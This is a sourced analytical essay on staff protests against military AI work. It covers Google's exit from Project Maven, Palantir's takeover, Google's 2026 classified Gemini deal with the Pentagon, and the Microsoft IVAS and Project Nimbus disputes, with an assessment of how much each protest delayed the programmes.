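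News of the contract began to spread inside Google in late February 2018, and Gizmodo and The Intercept published the story in March. Employees wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". According to Fortune (2018), they asked him to cancel the contract and enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

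Counts of the signatures differ mainly because people kept signing. The *New York Times* reported more than 3,000 in April, Gizmodo (2018) nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and a Bloomberg report in Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), more than 4,000 at the start of June. A late-June news report, reposted on a Thai government website, gives the highest figure, more than 4,600. That is between 6 and 7 per cent of a workforce of about 70,000.

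Far fewer people resigned. Gizmodo reported "about a dozen" resignations, Bloomberg "at least a dozen" and the late June report 13. Some of those who left also had other grievances, telling Gizmodo that executives had become less open with staff and objecting to some of the company's political decisions, such as its sponsorship of a conservative conference.

None of these reports describes a walkout over Maven. The idea probably comes from loose wording about the resignations. The Week's *Project Maven* wrote that about a dozen staff had "walked out", and Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* (2018) put the heading "Staff walk out" over a passage about people quitting. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) made a larger error, saying that a dozen employees walked out after Greene announced that Google would renew the contract.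 She announced that Google would not renew it, and the employees had already resigned by then. Google staff did hold a mass walkout in November 2018, but it was in protest at the company's handling of sexual harassment.

Managers at first defended the contract, including Greene at a staff meeting. A spokesperson said the software flagged images "for human review" and would save lives. Google also held debates with speakers on both sides. Outsiders added to the pressure, including more than 700 academics who signed their own letter. In mid-May Gizmodo still thought the protest had done little to sway the company. The Intercept published the leaked emails on 31 May. The next day, Greene told her division that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". As The Intercept noted, Google did not promise to refuse other military work.

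The emails also show that Google's sales staff expected the work to grow and saw it as a way into a far bigger contract, so without the protest Google would almost certainly have tried to renew. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the protesting employees and how much to the press. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, had warned colleagues that the contract would be "red meat to the media", and the company gave way the day after reporters showed that it had understated the contract's value. But the story might well have faded sooner if thousands of employees hadn't protested.

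### Who took over Google's work

Google gave the Pentagon nine months' notice and kept working on Maven. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Kent Walker, a Google senior vice president, then told staff in an email that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over. The Intercept, which obtained the email, reported that the new company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

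The new company kept Google's algorithms running, so Maven lost Google's engineers but not their work. During the protest, Google had said that it supplied only open-source software, which the military could have used without Google's help.

This arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the replacement company and stopped its work for Maven. Amazon and Microsoft now supply algorithms. Cukor had recruited Microsoft early in the programme, and Amazon was already handling some of Maven's computing in September 2017.

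Cukor also needed someone else to build the display, so after Google's decision he rang Palantir, whose software he had helped bring to Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir was reluctant because it saw itself as a data analysis company and did not want to make a pretty interface. Aki Jain, one of its senior people, told Manson that he and the company had also been biased against AI until Cukor changed his mind. In competition with other organisations, Palantir built a pilot in six months, which became the Maven Smart System, the software that US forces now use to combine data and choose targets.

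The Next Web's headline that Palantir "took over" Maven was therefore only partly right. Google's job went to several suppliers:

| Google's part | Who did it next | When | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for drone video | An unnamed company, using Google's algorithms; later Amazon and Microsoft | From March 2019; after early 2020 | None at the first change, uncertain at the second |
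| Map display for operators | Palantir | Work began in 2018 | Six to twelve months at most |
| Computing power | Google still, as an ordinary cloud service, for some of the work | From March 2019 | None |

Maven's funding also continued. A month after the news of Google's involvement broke, the Pentagon gave the programme another $100 million, more than three times the value of the contract Google's staff were protesting against. Palantir earned little from Maven at first, but in May 2024 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later raised the limit by $795 million. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial pictures, had taken over much of Maven's image work. It made its share a program of record in late 2023, six and a half years after Work's memo.

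### Trouble in Somalia, success in Ukraine

Six and a half years look slow compared with Work's 90-day sprints, but Google's exit does not seem to be the main reason, because most of Maven's known troubles started before the protest or had nothing to do with it.

Cukor's team met its first deadline, with algorithms running in Somalia by the end of 2017. It chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people, and partly because the armed services were resisting the project and a team member knew a commander there. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military intelligence users, but Manson heard that the software labelled everything in view and judged each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. The special operations troops soon disconnected it.

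The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the operators and help adjust the software. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During one live raid an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. But more than half of the detections were wrong. Maven reached over 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, but many potential users remained reluctant. Manson told Hendrix that it was "extremely shonky for years after that".

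The team's problems grew worse because it had to install its algorithms on military systems that predated cloud computing and came with heavy security checks. Google's engineers might have sped up some of this work, but they could not have removed the checks.

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for choosing targets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent people to a cell in Europe that looked for Russian forces and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. The system nearly failed, partly because its algorithms had been trained on images of Middle Eastern deserts and now had to find tanks in snow. Manson said on the radio programme Fresh Air (2026) that data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times, often causing delays of eight seconds. The team gathered new pictures of Russian equipment, and suppliers such as Microsoft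 and Amazon had to improve the algorithms overnight.

By May 2022 the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a phrase that let the Americans say they were not passing on targets. On some days they sent 70, and once 267. Manson and Kraus both treat the war as a turning point for Maven, which then spread through the armed forces. In February 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used it to narrow down some of the 85 targets that American forces struck in Iraq and Syria.

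Central Command used Maven on a much larger scale against Iran in 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. The system drew on more than 150 streams of data and included Claude, Anthropic's language model, which sped up the steps between finding a target and approving a strike. An official at the geospatial agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures come from an interested party, and Manson points out that American forces could have struck so many targets for reasons other than AI. There is less doubt that Maven has become routine. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reported in September that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

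### How much time the protest cost

Google's exit could have delayed the display more than any other part of the programme. According to a leaked internal timeline, Air Force analysts would start testing Google's product in June 2018, the month of the announcement. Cukor turned to Palantir after Google's decision and was working with it before the end of the year. The pilot took six months, so Palantir's display must have been ready between December 2018 and the middle of 2019, six to twelve months after Google's tests were due.

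That is an upper limit, because it assumes that Google would have kept to its timetable and that its first version would have been as useful as Palantir's pilot. Both assumptions are generous, given Maven's record in Somalia. Google's algorithms also stayed in service, so the rest of the programme continued while Palantir was building.

The second interruption, when Apple bought the company that was looking after the algorithms, is harder to assess. The protest was partly responsible, because the company would not have had the work if Google had stayed. It is unclear how long the gap lasted, but it can't have halted the programme, because around the same time Maven began training algorithms on satellite photographs and the 18th Airborne Corps began testing the display.

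Comparing Maven with another country's programme does not help much. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in 2025, so the timing of its adoption depended on the American programme.

Insiders give different impressions of how losing Google affected Maven. One Maven team member blamed Google's resistance for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. The victims "would have been alive", he wrote on LinkedIn, if the effort to put AI on drone cameras had not been delayed. His claim holds only if the protest, three years earlier, had delayed Maven significantly, the crew in Kabul would otherwise have been using the software, and it would have shown them something that changed their minds. Maven had been at eight or more sites in Afghanistan since 2018 but played no part in the Kabul strike. Users' reluctance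 may explain that better than the loss of a supplier.

Cukor's preferences suggest the opposite. He had known Palantir since about 2009, and Manson concludes that he always expected it to win the competition for the display. He had also failed to get the Google researchers he most wanted, so the part of Google that left Maven was a cloud business looking for customers. Palantir may even have got a usable display to the troops sooner than Google Cloud would have, in which case Google's exit sped up delivery. But Cukor has an interest in this account, since he has faced accusations of favouring Palantir. He disputes them, and Manson understands that none was ever upheld.

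In 2023 a senior commander who used the Maven Smart System gave it a C-plus, and several members of the military told Manson that they would switch if something better came along. Google never finished its version, so it is unclear whether it would have been better or would have had the same problems with snow and networks.

The dates are consistent with Google's exit delaying the display by up to six months and delaying Maven's routine use little or not at all. The war in Ukraine largely determined when Maven came into routine use. By February 2022 the corps had been testing the display for about two years, and another six months of practice would not have enabled algorithms trained on desert images to recognise tanks in snow.

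### The warnings of 2018

Work, who had left the Pentagon by the time of the protest, attacked Google's decision at a conference on 26 June 2018. Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports that he asked employees who feared their work might take lives to consider that it might also save 500 Americans or 500 allies. He hoped the decision was not "a canary in the coal mine" for the rest of the industry. He also complained that Google had opened an AI centre in China, and said he was sure the Chinese military would use its work. Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon* reports that other current and former officials feared "disastrous effects".

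Work did not say where the figure of 500 came from, and two speakers at the same event doubted that anyone could measure lives saved this way. The Kabul claim comes closest to an actual case, but it is weak. In the months after the warnings, Google's algorithms stayed in use, Palantir began its pilot and Maven kept its funding. None of this looks like a disaster. Work was also not a disinterested witness, because he had joined the advisory board of Govini, a data company whose founder spoke at length about why so few AI firms sold to the Pentagon.

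The protesters feared that Maven would help to kill people, and it has. It is harder to establish whether it has helped to kill the wrong people. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile apparently struck a girls' school and killed more than 165 people. A preliminary military inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence, and by late March 2026 investigators had not established whether Maven played any part.

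Work's canary warning was partly right. The protest ended Google's Maven work and, according to Fortune (2026), made the company wary of defence projects, but Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir carried on. Breaking Defense argued at the time that bureaucracy kept more companies away than ethics did, because the Pentagon was a small, low-margin customer with complicated rules. Govini's founder said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with it. If so, each supplier the Pentagon lost mattered a good deal, but the other 98 were staying away for reasons other than protest.

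### Secrecy, Palantir and the ethical principles

Maven has become more secret since 2018. In its first months Cukor described it at a public conference. Soon after the Google story broke, the Pentagon exempted it from Freedom of Information Act requests for government records, and its budget is also secret. The timing suggests that the protest was one reason for the exemption, and a Google sales executive had predicted that such requests could expose the contract. But Google and the Pentagon had hidden the company's role from the start, through ECS Federal and the ban on press releases, so the protest probably added to a secrecy that both already wanted. Staff can object only to contracts they know about, and Google's staff had found out about this one "more or less by accident", as an interviewer at WNYC Studios put it.

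Palantir's rise owes more to the protest, because Cukor made his call after Google decided to leave. Manson writes that Palantir was on its way out of the Pentagon when it won its first Maven contract, and one insider told her that Maven "brought Palantir back to life". Cukor liked Palantir, so it might still have found some role if Google had stayed, but building the display was Google's job. He seems to have chosen Palantir because he knew and liked its software, and there is no sign that he was looking for a firm with fewer scruples, although Palantir was one. It depends less than Google on public goodwill, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, talks with relish about supporting the military.

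Relying on a willing supplier also carries risks. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official, worries about a company becoming so essential that it can raise its prices or stop improving its product. Some of Manson's sources already think that Palantir charges too much. If they are right, the protest may have made Maven more expensive in the long run, though nobody has estimated the increase and Google might have become just as hard to replace.

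The protest may also have led the Pentagon to write rules for itself. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then the defence secretary, adopted five ethical principles, under which the department's AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In practice this means that:

- people use appropriate judgement and answer for what the system does;
- they take steps against unintended bias;
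- they keep its data and methods open to audit;
- they test it for clearly defined uses;
- they can switch it off if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended the principles in October 2019 after 15 months of consultation, so the consultation must have started in the summer of 2018, within weeks of Google's announcement. The board's director, Josh Marcuse, had said at the June conference that the Pentagon wanted to use AI safely and wanted companies to help. This makes the protest a likely trigger for the consultation, but the Pentagon might have adopted principles without it. The Pentagon had had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and many governments and companies were publishing AI principles at the time.

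There is little sign that the principles slowed Maven. The 18th Airborne Corps began testing the display for targeting in the year Esper adopted them. People had traditionally been involved at six points in the cycle that leads to a strike. When Manson studied the corps's procedures in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing them at three of these points, and at a fourth a person only supervised. One officer described how he agreed with the algorithm's findings: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A commander still made the final decision, so the corps could say it was exercising appropriate judgement.

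## Google's return to military work, 2018 to 2026

Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons lasted six years and eight months, but the company had returned to large defence contracts well before it deleted the promise. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. About a thousand employees objected, but this time management did not give way.

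### What the 2018 principles allowed

In June 2018, Google told its cloud staff that it would let the Maven contract lapse. That month, Sundar Pichai also published seven principles for the company's AI and a list of applications it would not pursue. Google ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It would pursue other risky uses only where the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

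The company also promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Employees had demanded a ban on all warfare technology, but the principles allowed Google to sell the military a cloud service or an office assistant from the first day. The principles were harder to apply to general-purpose models. Chatbots are not designed mainly to injure people, but an army can use one to pick targets, and lawyers could argue over whether that use counts as its "implementation".

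*Google just released a set of ethical principles*, a page from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, quotes Peter Asaro, who had co-written the academics' letter against Google's military work. He called the weapons pledge "really strong" but thought the surveillance pledge left too much room for interpretation, because norms differ around the world and Google had not said who would decide which ones applied.

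### Out of one cloud contract and into the next

In October 2018 Google said it would not bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), the $10 billion cloud contract that its sales team had hoped Maven would help it win. According to Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, a spokesperson said the company "couldn't be assured" that the work would align with its AI principles, and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. Firstpost pointed out that Google had provisional approval to handle data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. Google might well have lost the contest anyway, so the protest explains only part of the withdrawal, and the Pentagon lost a bidder that could not yet have done all the work.

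Google returned to military work in December 2022, when it won a share of the $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The company's 2018 principles did not forbid the contract.

Opposition was by then strongest at Google DeepMind, the AI lab that Google bought in 2014. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned that year, says Google bought the lab on an explicit promise never to use its AI for military purposes. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of the division, signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to drop its military contracts.

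In May 2025 Google announced that the Pentagon had cleared the company's isolated cloud systems for secret data, and that customers could run Gemini on them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a Gemini-based platform open to all defence personnel. In March 2026 Google added Gemini agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for the department's three million staff. The eight ready-made agents did office work such as summarising meetings, building budgets and checking proposals against the defence strategy.

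### Deleting the promise

Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. Google replaced the list with a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

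In Google's *Responsible AI*, Manyika and Hassabis gave three reasons for the change. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. Manyika and Hassabis also saw "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and thought democracies should win it, with companies and governments working together to support national security. From then on, Google would judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

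Google had applied that test in 2018 to risky uses that it had not banned. In 2025 it extended the test to weapons and surveillance, so an absolute limit became a matter of judgement. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. On the text alone, Turner was right to object that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later.

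On 11 February 2026, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that an internal ethics review came first. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", and a spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on projects where its models worked best, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. If the review did decide the matter, Google was still refusing to build an obvious weapon a year after deleting its promise to refuse such work. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI had also advanced, so the Pentagon still had entrants to choose from.

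### The agreement of April 2026

The news site The Information reported on 28 April 2026 that Google had signed. It had amended an existing Pentagon contract the day before, extending Gemini to classified networks, as Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* explains. Armed forces use such networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, among other things, Reuters noted. The known terms come from press reports, and they fall into four parts:

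- The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", in the wording that eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- The parties state that they do not intend Gemini for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, target selection included, and that it "should not be used" for either unless people properly oversee and control it.

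The last of these looks like the limit that employees wanted, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that it puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military would not use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but he found no such guarantee in Google's. He also read the clause on safety settings as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other clauses might weaken its assurances. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

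The word "lawful" also excludes less than it seems to. US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system, which legal experts told Nolan amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans.

The immediate danger on the battlefield is smaller, because models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously. He worried about the precedent, because later models will be more capable and companies will find it hard to tighten terms they have already granted. Google also cannot check how the military uses Gemini, because classified networks are not connected to Google's own systems and its staff cannot see soldiers' questions or the answers.

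### Letters, resignations and a union

Employees began organising two months before the signing, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing similar terms. In February about 800 Google employees and 100 from OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Within a day or two, Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project. Dean had publicly pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March he and other Google researchers signed a legal brief backing Anthropic in court.

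Turner had concluded that Google would ignore a mass petition, but that a few people Google could not replace might persuade Pichai. He drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules and took them to lunch with Dean, then sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to two senior policy staff. They never gave Turner an assessment. Senior managers kept telling him that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal.

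On 27 April, the day Google signed, more than 580 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. About a third of those who signed withheld their names because they feared retaliation, The Next Web reported. The number of signatories soon passed 600 and by early May reached around a thousand, according to the anonymous DeepMind researcher.

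Four people are known by name to have resigned over the agreement by late October:

- Turner, who published his reasons in the summer.
- René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Android. His resignation became public in June, and the headline in Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, comes from his own statement.
- Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who left in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work.
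- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through electricity grids. She stopped work the day after the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and left on 20 October, as Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports.

The BBC also found others who had left or were about to leave, but gave no total. Dean left in August to found a company. Turner notes that no public information links the Pentagon to his departure.

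On 5 May, DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people in London. The CWU said that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind voted in favour, but other employees did not vote, so the figure shows little about DeepMind as a whole (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. Google replied that the request was at a very early stage and that it valued dialogue with employees.

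### Google's case

*Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to staff the day after the signing. In an internal memo, Google said it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. It told the BBC that it reviews every public-sector contract against its acceptable-use policy and AI principles, has channels for employees to raise concerns, and forbids retaliation.

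Hassabis had made a fuller argument at a staff meeting in January, according to Claw Times's summary of a recording obtained by Business Insider. He said Google was "leaning more" into national security work, that he was "very comfortable" with this, and that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments". Tom Lue, a DeepMind vice president, added that the company weighed each project's benefits against its risks.

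The strongest part of this case is that Google's management, which voters cannot remove, should not veto the lawful military operations of an elected government. But Hassabis's argument does not answer the employees' main complaint, that Google could not see what it had agreed to. Lue's test requires an estimate of harm, which Google has no way to make on a sealed network. The ethics review could stop the drone contest because the contest was openly about drones, but as Turner notes, nobody has to tell Google when an officer uses Gemini to plan a strike.

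### Why the 2026 protest failed

A DeepMind researcher who supported the union told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and that it worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that management gave up. The table compares what Google stood to lose in each of the two disputes by continuing and by giving up.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision facing Google | Whether to renew one contract | Whether to extend existing work to classified networks |
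| Signatures | More than 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| Resignations | About a dozen within three months | Four named in six months, and several others |
| Other willing suppliers | Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir | OpenAI, xAI and others |
| Price of refusing | $9 million to $15 million and public criticism | Possible exclusion from defence work |

The last row changed most. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing the same language, and had given all AI contractors until 8 July to accept it. Google held far more government business than it had in 2018, and Turner listed its antitrust exposure among the pressures on it in a memo to colleagues. Fear of punishment may explain why Google accepted terms that its own managers had said it would reject, but not why it returned to defence work. The company deleted the pledge a year before the dispute, and Hassabis spoke of "leaning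 more" before the dispute became public.

Google left Maven in 2018 even though Amazon and Microsoft were ready to work on it, so rivals' willingness matters less than it might seem. By April 2026, however, OpenAI and xAI were already selling a similar product on similar terms, and a refusal by Google could no longer keep such models off classified networks. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did, but thinks Google could have formed a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. Google had little time to do so, because OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

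Layoffs are the reason former employees mention most. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting had weakened staff and that companies want to move money into AI, which they think may even replace engineers. This probably deterred many of the ordinary engineers whose signatures made the 2018 letter so long. Job insecurity is a poor explanation for AI researchers, who had bargaining power. Several of Google's best had left for competitors by August, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), while its next model was months late. Yet almost no researchers used that power against the contract. Few people resigned in 2018 either, so the number of resignations does not distinguish the two cases.

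Tighter control of internal communication has better support. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google never announced the 2026 agreement to staff, and the anonymous researcher said that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Google's dismissal in 2024 of employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its Israeli cloud contract, gave others a reason to keep quiet. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared for their careers and felt watched. But staff could still organise within DeepMind, where Turner's message in a discussion channel drew more than 125 supportive reactions and gave him a list of people to approach.

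This helps to explain why a smaller share of the workforce took part. The more than 4,000 signatures of 2018 were about 6 per cent of a workforce of some 70,000. A thousand signatures would be 1.4 per cent of a company that size, and Google is now much larger. Inside DeepMind the share was probably similar to that of 2018. If 200 people were 5 per cent of the division in 2024, Turner's 250 signatures would be about 6 per cent, though some came from Google's other research teams. Management therefore no longer faced discontent across the whole company, only among the people who build the models.

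Fear of China and Russia is the hardest factor to establish. The 2025 blog post mentions global competition without naming a country, and although Google rejoined the Pentagon's cloud programme ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, no document ties either decision to the war. But the protesters' demands had narrowed. The 2018 letter said that Google should not be in the business of war, while the 2026 letter asked it to refuse classified work, and Turner's draft contract would have allowed uses such as missile defence. Some of the agreement's strongest opponents thus accepted military work that the 2018 protesters had rejected.

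### How much the opposition delayed Gemini

Google still lost some of the Pentagon's trust because of the protests. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported in March 2026 that some officials were reluctant to rely on a company that had dropped a contract in 2018, and that the researchers' legal brief for Anthropic had added to their doubts. Turner believes his campaign made the Pentagon hesitate, and the officials' account supports him, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so.

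The hesitation probably delayed Gemini by two months at most, since OpenAI announced its classified agreement on 27 February and Google signed on 27 April. Some of that time had other causes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in March that the department was starting with unclassified networks, where most users were, before moving to classified ones. The Pentagon could meanwhile use OpenAI for the same kind of work, so its programme as a whole probably lost no time.

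## Staff protests over Microsoft's army headsets and Israel's cloud contracts

Of three other contracts that drew staff protests between 2019 and 2025, only one changed as the protesters wanted, and only partly. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped an Israeli intelligence unit from using some of its cloud and AI services, seven weeks after a newspaper reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft refused in 2019 to drop a contract for US Army headsets, and Google and Amazon have kept their cloud contract with the Israeli government. The headset programme ran years late for reasons unrelated to the protest.

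### The Army's headset

On 20 November 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a $479 million contract for the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), according to PC Gamer's *'We did not sign up to develop weapons' say Microsoft employees*. IVAS was a military version of HoloLens, a headset that lays digital images over what the wearer sees. The Army wanted it to give soldiers maps, night vision and the positions of their comrades, and planned to add software that recognises targets.

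Microsoft employees published an open letter against the army headset contract on 22 February 2019. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* reported that more than fifty had signed by then and that they demanded "a say in how our work is used". Within days, more than 250 had signed, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*. This was about one in 500 Microsoft employees, a far smaller share than had signed the Maven letter at Google.

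In a statement that GeekWire published, Microsoft said it had heard from many employees the previous autumn and remained committed to supplying the Defense Department, including the Army under this contract. Chief executive Satya Nadella told CNN the following Monday that the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

Microsoft won a far bigger order in March 2021, when the Army agreed to buy as many as 120,000 headsets for up to $21.9 billion over ten years. The Army planned to equip the first units that year, but that October it postponed this to September 2022 to allow more testing. The Pentagon's inspector general warned in April 2022 that the Army could waste the whole sum on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

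An operational test in mid-2022 confirmed the inspector general's doubts. Most soldiers had symptoms such as headaches, eyestrain or nausea, and more than 80 per cent of those who felt discomfort did so within three hours. Testers also complained that light from the display could give away their position. Congress refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 more headsets and let it spend $40 million of that on a better version instead.

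In February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril, a defence technology company, announced that Anduril would take over production and development of IVAS, and the Army approved the transfer that April. Microsoft had stopped making HoloLens 2, the commercial product IVAS depended on, a few months earlier. In September 2025 the Army paid Anduril and a smaller company, Rivet, to build competing prototypes of a successor. The headset was still not in routine use four years after the planned date.

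The army headset programme slipped and Microsoft eventually left it, but employees' moral objections probably caused none of the delay. Microsoft never paused work because of the staff petition, and six years passed before Anduril took over. Every documented postponement followed from testing or from soldiers' reactions, including complaints about comfort and safety. A few engineers may have refused to work on the headset, but there is no sign that the project ran short of staff.

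### Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The companies won it in 2021, and its details were secret, according to IsraelValley's *Project Nimbus* (2026). The contract covers ministries and other public bodies as well as the defence establishment. The companies also promised to build data centres in Israel so that government data would not come under foreign regulators.

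Google said that Nimbus was not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The protesters did not believe this, and in April 2024 *Time* reported that Israel's Defence Ministry had its own secure entry point to Google's cloud. But a ministry may use a cloud for payroll as well as intelligence, and outsiders cannot tell how much it uses the cloud for each.

Opposition began in October 2021, when nearly 400 Google and Amazon employees published an anonymous letter calling on their companies to withdraw from their cloud contract with Israel. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that brought these employees together with Muslim and Jewish groups, organised demonstrations over the next few years. On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, its supporters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head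 of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people.

Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the campaign's count. The company said each had taken part in disrupting its offices. The campaign said Google had also dismissed bystanders, and some of those dismissed took their case to the US labour board.

Neither Google nor Amazon is known to have changed the Israeli cloud contract in response to the protest. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reports that government use of the contract has grown as more Israeli ministries move to the two companies. In 2026 the Finance Ministry decided to replace Microsoft's Office programs with Google's equivalents. The protest may have affected how Google later treated its staff, but it is not known to have deprived the Israeli government of any service.

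The contract helps to explain this. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, people in the industry believe that Google and Amazon accepted protections that make it hard for them to cancel. *The Guardian* reported in October 2025, from leaked Israeli documents, that the companies may not suspend Israel's access even if a customer breaches their terms of service. Israeli officials wanted this rule partly because they feared that employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw. Google's exit from Maven after staff protests, three years before the contract, gave them good reason for that fear and may have led them to seek the protection.

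### How Microsoft came to cut off Unit 8200

Microsoft had no such agreement with Israel. It had lost the Nimbus tender, and it sold software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation to the Defence Ministry under Microsoft's standard commercial terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

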